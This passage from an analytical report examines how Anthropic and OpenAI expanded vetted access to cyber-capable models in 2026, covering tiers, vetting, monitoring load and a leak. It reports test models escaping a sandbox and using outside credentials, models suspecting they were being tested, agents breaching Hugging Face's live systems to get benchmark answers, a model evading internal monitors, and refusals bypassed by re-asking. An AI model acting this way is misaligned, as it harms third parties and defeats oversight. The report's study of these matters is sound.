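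OpenAI did apply one criterion that it had set in advance. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy for judging dangerous capabilities, has a "High" and a "Critical" level for cyber skill, and the company found that GPT-5.6-Cyber reached the first but not the second. Days earlier, it had delayed another model, Astra, because of critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). This was better than having no threshold, but OpenAI postponed publishing the full evaluation of GPT-5.6-Cyber until after the launch. The threshold also determines how capable a model can be before OpenAI needs stronger safeguards, but not how many people should have access to it.

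Two days later, on 12 August, GPT-5.6 Cyber launched on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts models from several developers, for eligible customers only, according to AWS's *Daybreak Red*. OpenAI had warned in April that it might see less of what users were doing on outside platforms. It had evidently found terms on which it would accept this reduced visibility, but customers of the programme could not have predicted those terms from the April warning.

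On 5 November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a limited number of Daybreak Red customers would get it first. OpenAI says the model does better than Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. In August, Astra's hacking ability had been a reason to delay a release. Three months later, OpenAI was giving selected customers GPT-6 Cyber, with tighter identity checks and more monitoring. It had also trained the model to leave alone any system its user had not told it to test. This is how planned growth should look when capability rises, provided the new safeguards work.

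Johnson also describes a dispute over whether OpenAI was expanding its own use of members' data. The company had told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from sessions on their personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Members objected that they might be training a competitor. OpenAI then said that they could still opt out of training, and that it wanted the data only to prevent abuse. Its first message had not made clear whether it would use the data to catch misuse or to build a better product. The second use would be a new purpose, because the records are kept to catch misuse.

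### The steps side by side

The table sets out the main changes by the five dimensions of scope. A dash means no reported change.

| Step | Who | Uses | Channels | Model and safeguards | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 7 April | About 50 organisations | Securing own and open-source software | Anthropic's interface and three outside clouds | Mythos Preview | "Many months", no end date |
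| Anthropic, 2 June | About 150 more | Patches and pre-release checks | – | – | – |
| Anthropic, June | The public, for Fable 5 only | Cyber work stays blocked for the public | – | Mythos 5 for partners, filtered Fable 5 for others | – |
| Anthropic, 21 August | Enterprise customers | Scanning code they own | Claude Security, with partners' products to follow | Mythos 5, output only | – |
| Anthropic, 6 October, per Help Net Security | Any qualifying organisation, and individuals in the lowest tier | Three levels of security work | Amazon Bedrock for some customers only | Mythos 5.1, with filters set by tier | – |
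| Anthropic, by November | Vetted life scientists | Biology research | – | Mythos 5.2 | – |
| OpenAI, 5 February | Verified individuals and invited teams | Defensive security work | – | GPT-5.3-Codex with fewer obstacles | Pilot, no end date |
| OpenAI, 14 April | Aim of thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams | Analysis of compiled software | – | GPT-5.4-Cyber in the top tiers | – |
| OpenAI, 7 May | Defenders of critical infrastructure | Authorised attacks on live targets | – | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Preview, no end date |
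| OpenAI, June, per Axios | Security vendors and their customers | Protecting customers' systems | Vendors' products | GPT-5.5 with trusted access | – |
| OpenAI, 10 August | Approved individuals and organisations in both tiers | Nearly all advanced requests in Daybreak Red | Amazon Bedrock two days later | Unfiltered GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5.6-Cyber | – |
| OpenAI, 5 November, per Johnson | Some Daybreak Red customers | – | – | GPT-6 Cyber with more monitoring | – |

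The companies decided on and announced all these steps, so the programmes as a whole did not grow through scope creep. Both companies must have known that vendors had started building products on the models. But they mostly had not published, in advance, conditions under which they would wait before expanding access.

Duration is the exception, because the companies made no visible decisions about it. Anthropic expected Glasswing to last for months, and OpenAI called its programme a pilot, but neither said when a permission would lapse unless renewed. An organisation that Anthropic admitted in April could keep its access through two changes of model and a merger of programmes. That may well be sensible for a company that maintains an operating system, but the continued access would be easier to defend if Anthropic had reconsidered whether to grant it.

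### How many people have access?

Neither company has published enough data to show how its number of users has grown. Anthropic gave the number of organisations twice, about 50 in April and 150 more in June. Its later announcements describe types of customer rather than give numbers, and in October it expected "many" companies to qualify for the lowest tier. In the early figures, a bank with two trained analysts counts the same as a software company with hundreds of engineers.

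OpenAI's figures are vaguer. In April it stated an aim of "thousands" of individuals, and in November it described "thousands" of professionals as participants. The programme could have grown from 2,000 people to 9,000, or hardly at all. The most precise figure, about 30 partners for the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, covers only one model at one time.

Customers of security products are even harder to count, because someone whose scanner runs on a restricted model may not know it, and the vendor may not report it. Counting these customers as approved users would be misleading, since most can't instruct the model. But leaving them out would make the August programmes look much like the May ones, even though the models were reaching many more systems by August.

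Price also affects how much a partner can use a model it has access to. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens after the free credits (a token is a word or part of one). In November, Mythos 5.2 started at $8. A partner with a fixed budget could therefore feed the newer model about three times as much code under the same permission.

Anthropic has disclosed more about results. In June it said Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. By October it had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds between April and July, and more than 33,000 rated high or critical, counting its own scans of open-source code. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic thought the true impact was at least five times higher, because the figures came from a survey of a limited number of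 partners.

These numbers are good evidence that defenders used their access. They do not show whether the 150 organisations that joined in June found flaws at the same rate as the first 50. That comparison would help Anthropic decide whether adding the next thousand organisations would do more good than having more engineers write patches at the existing partners. A count of flaws also cannot show whether anyone used the model to break into a system.

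### When an approved user gets a stronger model

Access is most likely to expand beyond its original scope where companies add new models to existing permissions. Anthropic extended every tier to future models in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Help Net Security reported the release of Mythos 5.2 on 10 November, five weeks after the tiers opened. Anthropic's help page now lists the model in all three tiers.

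Mythos 5.2 was considerably stronger than Mythos 5.1. Anthropic tested whether the models could rediscover 1,829 flaws that other people had published. Mythos 5.1 found 78.3% of them and Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, or about 200 more. On simulated operations with many steps, the score rose from 61.7% to 76.3%. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said the new model had roughly doubled the old one's results in its scans.

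Mythos 5.2 was also less likely than earlier versions to reach outside its sandbox, an enclosed environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. Anthropic put its models into more than 1,800 test scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Keeping approved users on the older model would therefore have exposed them to more of this risk. The result is less certain than it looks, because Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion more often that it was being tested, and a model that suspects a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

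Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2, had three outside organisations test it before release, and chose to confine it to verified users. But deciding that a model is safe enough for verified users is different from deciding that each existing user should have it. A reviewer who approved a bug hunter for Mythos 5.1 in October judged that person's record against that model. If nobody reviewed the approval again in November, the growth in capability was creep for that user, much as in the invented case of the scanner whose contract covered successors.

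There is some sign that Anthropic reassesses users who already have access. Help Net Security reported that in October the company would automatically evaluate members of the old verification programme for the new models, while leaving their settings for previous models in place. Glasswing members kept their approval only for models they already used. Both arrangements imply a further check before a user gets a stronger model. That check limits access only if it can lead to a refusal, and Anthropic has not said how many members failed it.

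Requiring everyone to reapply for each new model would be excessive when models arrive every few weeks. Reviewers would spend their time on hospitals and browser makers whose circumstances had not changed, and defenders would fall behind. Anthropic could instead review only the users for whom a new model makes a real difference, such as individuals who would get much better help with exploits.

Customers can reach OpenAI's most permissive models under the name "gpt-daybreak-red-latest". OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* describes this name as an alias, which the company can point at any model it chooses, and lists GPT-5.6-Cyber as the default. Software that uses the alias could therefore start running on a successor without customers changing their code. However, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to only some Daybreak Red customers at first, so approval for the tier did not bring immediate access to the newest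 model. Starting again with a smaller group gives OpenAI a chance to decide who should have the stronger model, provided it doesn't later move everyone else to that model by redirecting the alias.

Claude Security's Enterprise customers had no approval to revisit when Anthropic moved their scans from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, and many of them remained outside the verification programme. They still receive only findings and suggested fixes, but the findings now include flaws that the earlier model would have missed. This helps companies scanning their own code, but it equally helps an intruder scanning someone else's.

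## Why does access widen, and how good are the reasons?

Anthropic and OpenAI widened access to their cyber models throughout 2026 while warning that the same models could help attackers. Both argue that software gets safer when more defenders have the models, and that attackers will soon have comparable ones anyway. OpenAI adds that a company shouldn't decide by hand who may defend themselves. Others point out that no disaster has followed so far. These arguments vary considerably in quality. Access also widens because of pressures nobody would offer as an argument, such as a customer's reluctance to give up a useful tool.

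### Do more defenders make software safer?

When a defender finds a software flaw before an attacker does, the software's owner can fix it in time. If the software is a library used in thousands of products, one fix protects the users of all of them. Giving more defenders a strong model should therefore leave attackers with fewer ways in, even to organisations that never get the model.

Anthropic and its Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws (ones rated high or critical) by 22 May, which shows how quickly defenders can work. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought the model's false alarm rate was better than human testers'. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, a public model.

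Outsiders can't check the partners' totals. But Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and in May it published what had happened to the flaws that the model rated serious. Six independent security firms did most of the reviewing.

| Stage | Flaws |
| --- | --- |
| The model rated them serious | 6,202 |
| Reviewers had assessed them | 1,752 |
| Reviewers confirmed that they were real | 1,587 (90.6% of those assessed) |
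| Reviewers confirmed that they were serious | 1,094 (62.4% of those assessed) |
| Anthropic had reported them to maintainers | 530, including some that only the model had rated |
| Maintainers had patched them | 75 |

The model was usually right that a flaw existed, though nearly a third of the real flaws were less serious than it had estimated. Most of the drop-off between finding flaws and fixing them came later. Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported, and some had asked the company to slow down. Anthropic acknowledged that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, reporting and repairing them. It also suggested that the figure was low because most of the customary 90 days before a flaw becomes public remained, and because some maintainers had probably repaired flaws without announcing it.

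The autumn figures are not much better, which suggests that time was not the main problem. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers exploit, counted 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger in September (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). By 2 November there were 217, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), although Anthropic had added 4,613 findings to the ledger in between. The magazine compares the 217 with all 37,966 flaws the scan had turned up, which gives about 0.6%, but this is too harsh because Anthropic had not yet checked most of them. Even so, maintainers had publicly fixed only about 4% of the roughly 5,100 valid flaws Anthropic had reported.

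Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, called the April launch an "amazingly successful marketing stunt" in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), after the model found a single vulnerability in his code. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic had sent him 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 described no vulnerability, and he had confirmed six as low-severity. Curl had already been audited unusually thoroughly, so it was a poor place to look for flaws, but a volunteer still has to read every false report before rejecting it.

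Partners can repair their own code without waiting for volunteers, but Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches released by October, against more than 135,000 flaws found. That is about 7% if each patch repairs one flaw. The partners' figures came from only 33 organisations. Anthropic estimates that the true impact is at least five times higher, which roughly matches the assumption that the other partners found as many flaws each. However, the organisations that answered may have been the keenest users.

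A backlog of known flaws is risky because once a developer publishes a patch, attackers can learn about the flaw and target everyone who hasn't installed it. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, reports that the average time from disclosure to a confirmed exploit fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. It also cites a survey in which only 15% of organisations with industrial control systems applied patches at least monthly. A burst of discoveries could therefore leave hospitals and water utilities worse off for a while, even if every defender behaves well.

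It is also unclear how much of the benefit depends on the restricted model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April, and 262% more in May, than the 2025 baseline. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, and Epoch thinks earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. The advance was clearer in writing exploits, where Epoch put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. Defenders can use a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real, which saves reviewers time, but they can repair many flaws without the exploit an attacker would need to get in.

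Anthropic's own figures for Claude Security also suggest that public models can do much of this work. In the product's first three weeks, when it ran on the public model Opus 4.7, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The open-source ledger listed only about a tenth as many as fixed after seven months. Anthropic attributes the speed to companies repairing their own code.

The case for admitting more defenders is therefore strong for organisations that own code and employ people who can fix it, though many of them might do well with a public model. It is weaker for people who look for flaws in other people's code, because they add reports to a queue that maintainers already can't clear. Admitting them makes more sense if they send tested patches with their reports.

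### Who should choose the defenders?

OpenAI argues that, as far as possible, nobody should hand-pick who gets access. In April it named "democratized access" as one of its principles, and it plans to replace manual decisions with automated checks to let in legitimate defenders "large and small". Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that no one should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

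Security companies act as though being chosen matters. In June, Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A vendor with the model may be able to sell a better product than a rival without it. Lobbying favours companies with contacts and spare staff. IAPS noted in April that Glasswing appeared to leave out large makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric. Outsiders also couldn't tell how much of the help was reaching open-source maintainers.

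Some people who are already in a programme think their access is too narrow. The Vanguard USA (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that security researchers object to the limits on Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's lower tier. The researchers say the limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. In OpenAI's test of advanced requests, Daybreak Blue completed hardly more than ordinary access did, which partly supports their complaint. But the test covered work such as building exploit chains, which OpenAI reserves for Daybreak Red, and individuals can apply for that tier too.

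The most concrete example of harm from refusals comes from July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* quotes Alex Goller, an architect at the security company Illumio, as saying that Hugging Face's responders could not use frontier models during the incident. He thought Daybreak Blue closed that gap. People dealing with a break-in can't wait weeks for a company to review their application, so there is a good case for approving likely responders in advance.

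The fairness argument, though, is a weaker general case for wide access than its supporters suggest, because it is an objection to arbitrary selection. A company can meet much of that objection without admitting more people, by publishing its criteria, explaining refusals and letting applicants appeal. OpenAI has also still chosen who gets access. It offered GPT-5.4-Cyber first to vetted vendors, organisations and researchers, and later selected the vendors that could build products on its models. Automating admission would make these choices more consistent, but OpenAI would still write the rules.

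Wide access also spreads power among defenders without taking any from the developers. If 5,000 security companies rely on models from Anthropic and OpenAI instead of 50, those two suppliers can disrupt far more of the industry by withdrawing access. Anyone worried mainly about concentrated power should care more about who can grant and withdraw access than about how many users have it.

### How soon will attackers have the same models?

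In August, OpenAI wrote that defenders had a "narrowing window" to prepare before attackers used AI at scale. In June, Anthropic estimated that rivals would catch up within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027, but it did not explain how it arrived at that range.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured something close to this in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. It matched each open-weight model with a closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their release dates. On 70 short cyber tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good as the best closed models from February. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI concluded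 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. Safeguards hardly hindered the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model AISI tested, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again. Attackers would also save money by using open models. One long run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

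AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict when open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made, so adding 4 to 7 months to Mythos Preview's April launch doesn't reliably show that attackers would have an equivalent between August and November. IAPS, working from an estimate that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones, thought adversaries could reach the level of Opus 4.6 by September and that of Mythos by November or sooner. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks in June, three months before IAPS's September date, but did not match it on the network attack.

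A short lead is a good reason to get strong models to defenders early. Restriction can still help, because even a few months' delay gives people time to repair software. Judging by the repair figures, open-source maintainers have not been able to make much use of that time, which weakens the cases for restriction and early access about equally.

The argument also works better for old models than for new ones. Once attackers can download an equivalent, keeping a hosted model from the public protects little, as OpenAI found with GPT-2 in 2019, so the developer could release the older model to everyone. This doesn't justify giving existing users its successor, which attackers can't yet match. Anthropic needs another reason to extend a permission to future models, because each stronger model gives the developer a new lead to protect.

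### What can a record without incidents prove?

Sceptics of restriction point out that earlier warnings did not come true. Epoch AI describes people noting that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe. Some of them, however, were comparing it with an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview. In August, Garrity said on the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of recorded flaws was far higher but the number that attackers exploited wasn't growing year over year. This is useful evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but weaker evidence about trusted access, because the public used GPT-5.5 with its filters on.

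In an access programme, the same reasoning might be "we admitted 200 organisations and nothing went wrong, so we can admit 5,000". Statisticians have a simple test for it called the rule of three.

Suppose each of *n* participants independently has the same chance *p* of causing a serious incident in a year. The chance that none of them causes one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls as *p* rises. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a year without a serious incident would have had only a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

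For 200 participants, the bound is 3/200, or 1.5% per participant. At that rate, 5,000 similar participants would cause about 75 incidents a year on average. The true number may be zero, but a year without incidents among 200 participants can't rule out 75 among 5,000. To lower the bound for 5,000 participants to one expected incident a year, the programme would need a year without incidents among 15,000.

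The calculation depends on assumptions that mostly favour the programme:

- Later participants resemble earlier ones. Developers usually admit the people they trust most first, so later entrants may be riskier.
- Participants fail independently. If 40 of them use the same contractor and an intruder steals that contractor's login, they are not 40 separate tests.
- The permission stays the same. A record with one model, or over two months, says little about a stronger model over a year.
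- Someone notices every incident. The rule counts an undetected incident as none. If the developer would detect only half of them, the bound doubles to 3% each, or about 150 incidents among 5,000 participants.

A developer has more evidence than its count of past incidents. It has also checked identities, watched how people use the model and tested its filters, and any of these may justify believing that the rate is far below 1.5%. If so, the developer should publish those results, because they support the expansion and the clean record adds little.

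Counting misuse by participants can also miss serious failures. Shivam (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* that the Hugging Face breach came from OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both set to refuse fewer cyber requests. The models reached Hugging Face's live systems while trying to get the answers to a benchmark. No outside participant had misused anything, so OpenAI could have reported no misuse in its access programme that month.

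### Pressures that are not reasons

The developers earn money from restricted models. Anthropic charged $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, plus a charge for input. Axios noted in June that Anthropic and OpenAI were also considering going public. OpenAI had given income as one of its reasons for selling access to GPT-3, which is direct evidence of a motive. We can only infer that this motive decided any particular expansion in 2026, and both companies could presumably have sold more by releasing their least restricted models to everyone.

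Users also come to depend on the models they have access to, especially once they build them into products. In August, Axios named Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the companies that could build OpenAI's models into their security products and services. Once a company has done that, withdrawing the model also affects customers who never dealt with OpenAI. The integration is well documented, but nobody has shown that it stopped a developer from withdrawing access. Anthropic let Glasswing members keep their existing models without reapproval, but it may simply have judged that they still deserved access.

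Developers also hear far more about wrong refusals than about wrong approvals, because a defender who is refused can complain, whereas a criminal with an approved account keeps quiet. There is direct evidence that complaints about refusals lead developers to loosen safeguards. Axios reported that OpenAI designed GPT-5.4-Cyber to reduce "unnecessary friction" after some partners ran into refusals of dual-use requests. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* likewise explains OpenAI's programme as a response to guardrails that slowed defenders as well as attackers.

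OpenAI was right to listen, because wrong refusals do harm. But a developer that hears about only one kind of mistake will tend to correct only that kind. A plausible inference is that developers therefore underestimate wrong approvals. Testing this would require examining a random sample of approved users, including those who had given no cause for suspicion.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke up shortly after launch in 1986, killing its crew. On earlier flights, engineers had found that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the booster rockets, damage the design did not allow for. They took each safe return as a sign that the damage was tolerable, and they came to accept more of it. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The people involved largely followed their organisation's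 procedures, so they did not see themselves as breaking rules.

An access programme could drift in the same way. Staff might approve an applicant with incomplete paperwork because the last such applicant caused no trouble, or let a review slip because the previous delay did no harm. After a year, these exceptions would be normal practice. This is an inference by analogy, since no published study shows it happening in an AI access programme. It would also be hard to show from outside. Vaughan could measure the drift at NASA against the engineers' design standard, but AI developers have mostly not published the level of misuse or the review delay that would make them stop.

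OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach is evidence of the opposite. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber with a simulation modelled on that incident. But the breach was public and embarrassing, whereas the engineers Vaughan studied misjudged warnings that had so far done no harm. Outsiders rarely learn how an AI developer handles warnings of that kind.

### Which facts are in dispute?

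Supporters of narrow and of wide access mostly agree that defenders should have good tools. Much of their disagreement is about checkable facts.

- **Does the restricted model make the difference?** Wide access matters more if Mythos finds flaws that public models miss. It matters less if the gains came from spending. Running both kinds of model on the same code with the same budget would help to settle this.
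- **Can repairs catch up?** Supporters of wide access expect the models to write and test patches as well as find flaws. If so, the share of reported flaws that maintainers fix should rise well above 4%. If it stays there while reports multiply, admitting more people to search open-source code will do little good.
- **How long does a lead last?** A gap of four months leaves little time for repairs, while a year would make restriction much more worthwhile. AISI could answer this for Mythos Preview by repeating its comparison until an open-weight model matches it.
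- **How often do approved users cause harm, and would anyone notice?** Supporters of wide access think that identity checks and monitoring keep the rate very low. Supporters of narrow access doubt that the developers would detect a careful intruder. This is the hardest disagreement for outsiders to settle, because the developers hold most of the records.

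## Do the programmes' controls keep up as numbers grow?

An access programme gets harder to control as it grows, even if each new member is as trustworthy as the first. Two calculations with illustrative inputs show how much harder, though the real rates in any programme could be far higher or lower.

Suppose that each account has a 0.1% chance per year of being misused by its owner or taken over by someone else. If the accounts are independent, the chance of at least one case among *n* accounts in a year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Suppose also that each account sends 1,000 requests a day, that safeguard classifiers flag 0.1% of those requests, and that a person needs ten minutes to review each flag. Each account then produces one flag a day on average, so a reviewer working eight hours a day can cover 48 accounts.

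| Accounts | Chance of at least one case in a year | Average cases in a year | Flags a day | Full-time reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 5% | 0.05 | 50 | 1 |
| 200 | 18% | 0.2 | 200 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 5 | 5,000 | 104 |

Better vetting lowers the risk per account, but it would have to lower it a hundredfold, to 0.001%, for 5,000 accounts to be as safe as 50 were. A tenfold reduction would still leave a 39% chance of at least one case. A large programme can't count on keeping out everyone who would cause trouble, so it needs to detect bad accounts quickly and limit what they can do in the meantime.

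Reviewing is easier to fix, because the work grows only in proportion to the number of accounts and a company can hire more reviewers. The danger is that it hires them too late. If a developer admits 5,000 accounts with 50 reviewers, the reviewers handle 2,400 flags a day and leave 2,600 unreviewed. After 30 days, 78,000 flags are waiting, and some may concern a break-in that is still going on.

If a second model screens each flag first and dismisses 95% of them, people have to read only 250 of the 5,000, which takes about five reviewers instead of 104. But the second model will also dismiss some real misuse. If one flag in 1,000 is real and the model wrongly dismisses a tenth of the real ones, it misses a real flag about every 200 days with 50 accounts and every two days with 5,000.

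Such misses matter less if a misused account sets off several flags, since one that reaches a person may be enough, but more if the user has found a wording that the model reliably passes and keeps using it. Rereading dismissed flags would be a slow way to find misses, because only about one in 9,500 would be real in this example. Two reviewers rereading 100 a day between them would find one roughly every three months. Sending known attacks through the system and counting how many reach a person would be much quicker.

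Developers already use automated monitoring at a scale that people could not match. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly and monitors the model for misbehaviour in all use involving tools, at "significant compute cost", according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). However, the model could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors in adversarial tests.

### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

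On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised people had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). The company said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment.

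The other details come from Bloomberg. The group met in a private online chat about unreleased AI models and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. A person working for one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have helped. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Bloomberg also reported that the group had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. If that is right, the unauthorised use lasted at least two weeks.

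The demonstration is good evidence that the group had the model. The claim that the group did no harm is weaker, because outsiders can't check how it used the model. Anthropic also didn't say in its April statement how many people had used the model or whether the company had noticed them before Bloomberg asked.

David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen". He thought thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access and that each additional person made a leak more likely. The first calculation supports his reasoning. Fifty organisations with 100 users each have 5,000 accounts in total, so a programme that seems to belong in the first row of the table may belong in the last.

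The incident is poor evidence that growth causes leaks, though. By Bloomberg's account, it began on the first day, when the programme was at its smallest, and came through one of Anthropic's suppliers. Counts of approved organisations don't include suppliers, and the entry conditions Anthropic later published apply to customers, not suppliers. To know its exposure, a developer has to count everyone who can access the model, including contractors and its own staff.

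### What Anthropic requires in each tier

The table summarises the entry conditions and limits that Anthropic listed on 2 December for the three tiers. Phishing-resistant sign-in uses a method that a fake login page can't capture, such as a physical security key.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | Identity or business check, and a description of the security work | Also proof of an established testing team or firm | Also authority to test critical systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
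| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security that organisations declare | Multi-factor sign-in and keys replaced weekly | Phishing-resistant sign-in, weekly keys, company accounts and devices, control of outgoing network traffic, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but running late | None |

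The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the type of applicant. An in-house team has to show that its employer runs a serious security programme, for instance with a current security certificate. It also has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and give some proof of skill. An established testing firm has to make the security declarations and provide only one item from a list. That item can be a recent public credit for reporting a flaw, which shows that the firm can find flaws but not that it is careful about whose systems it tests. A smaller firm with none of the listed items has to meet more requirements, including a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers.

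Under its October rules, Anthropic also weighs the risk that someone could compel an organisation to hand over access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

The limits of 75 and 25 users are among the firmest controls, because they don't depend on a reviewer noticing a problem. If an organisation exceeds its limit in Claude Console, the site where developers manage their use of Anthropic's models, all its workspaces lose programme access until it is back within the limit. Administrators count towards the limit, and only people on the team named in the application can join. But the limits apply to each organisation separately. Two hundred organisations with red teams of 75 would have 15,000 users, and Anthropic states no limit on the number of organisations in its rules.

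A workspace is part of a customer's account with its own members and settings. Customers who use the Console have to assign the programme to a workspace other than the default one, and access stays inactive until that workspace's settings meet the tier's requirements. This keeps ordinary projects from accidentally running with looser filters.

Some of those settings concern API keys, which are passwords that let a program use the model. Until 15 December, Defense Access allows only keys that expire within seven days; after that, it allows no keys. In the Console, the two higher tiers already require customers to turn keys off. A stolen seven-day key stops working within a week even if nobody notices the theft. Short-lived keys don't protect against an employee with a valid login, or against a thief who can read each new key as the company creates it.

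A firm that wants to use the model for customers, and not only for internal work, needs separate approval for each service. Each service must have a named security contact and a company officer who signs off on it. In October, Anthropic accepted applications only for managed services, in which the firm's own staff use the model and customers receive finished work, and told firms that applications for products would open later. By December it also accepted products that customers can use but not instruct, provided they run under Defense Access and Anthropic retains the data. It still did not accept products that let customers prompt the model themselves. Anthropic has thus been more cautious where it knows less about the end user.

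### The lowest tier has the fewest limits

An organisation with Defense Access can give it to any number of people unless Anthropic sets a limit, and its administrators can add them without a new application. On Enterprise plans and in the Console, administrators can choose whom to include, but on Team plans approval applies to every user. Anthropic advises organisations not to give access to staff who don't do security work. A company on a Team plan can't follow that advice without moving those staff to a different account.

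A looser entry check is reasonable for a tier that permits less, but a large number of users can cancel out the difference in risk. In Anthropic's simulated operations, Opus 5.5 succeeded 8.5 times as often under Red Team Access as under Defense Access. If users in both tiers were equally likely to misuse the model and that ratio held in real use, a company with 640 Defense users would pose slightly more risk than one with a full red team of 75. The test was small and simulated, so the ratio is rough, but it suggests that Anthropic should also set a limit for the tier that will probably have the most users.

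Anthropic's waiting times give some indication of whether its staff are keeping up with applications. In July, before the programme included Mythos, the company aimed to decide within two business days, according to its *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*. In October, the target was seven business days. By December, it was two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though high demand was making waits longer.

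The delay is a mildly good sign, since Anthropic could have shortened the queue by checking less. But it concerns only applications. The help page doesn't include how long it takes to review flagged requests, or how many flags and reviewers there are. With those figures, an outsider could redo the second calculation with real inputs and work out how many participants the reviewers could handle.

### How OpenAI controls Daybreak

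OpenAI lists its controls on Daybreak as identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal declarations. It applies them differently to individuals and organisations.

An individual must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, pass an identity check and protect the account with a physical security key. OpenAI checks the key's model when the user registers it, so a passkey stored on a phone doesn't count. A user who removes the key or switches to an ineligible plan can lose access, and must then fix the problem and go through review again to regain it. OpenAI therefore checks eligibility continuously, but only for the requirements that can be checked by software.

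An organisation's administrator has to submit its application, and OpenAI may ask about the company's security work, its capabilities and the workspace it expects to use. OpenAI also considers how well the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A contract or purchase doesn't guarantee access, which is a useful rule because OpenAI earns money from the customers it admits.

Daybreak Red has become harder to enter. Individuals could apply in August, but by 30 November OpenAI accepted only organisations. Some individuals may have had access as exceptions. So a developer can tighten its conditions while the programme as a whole grows.

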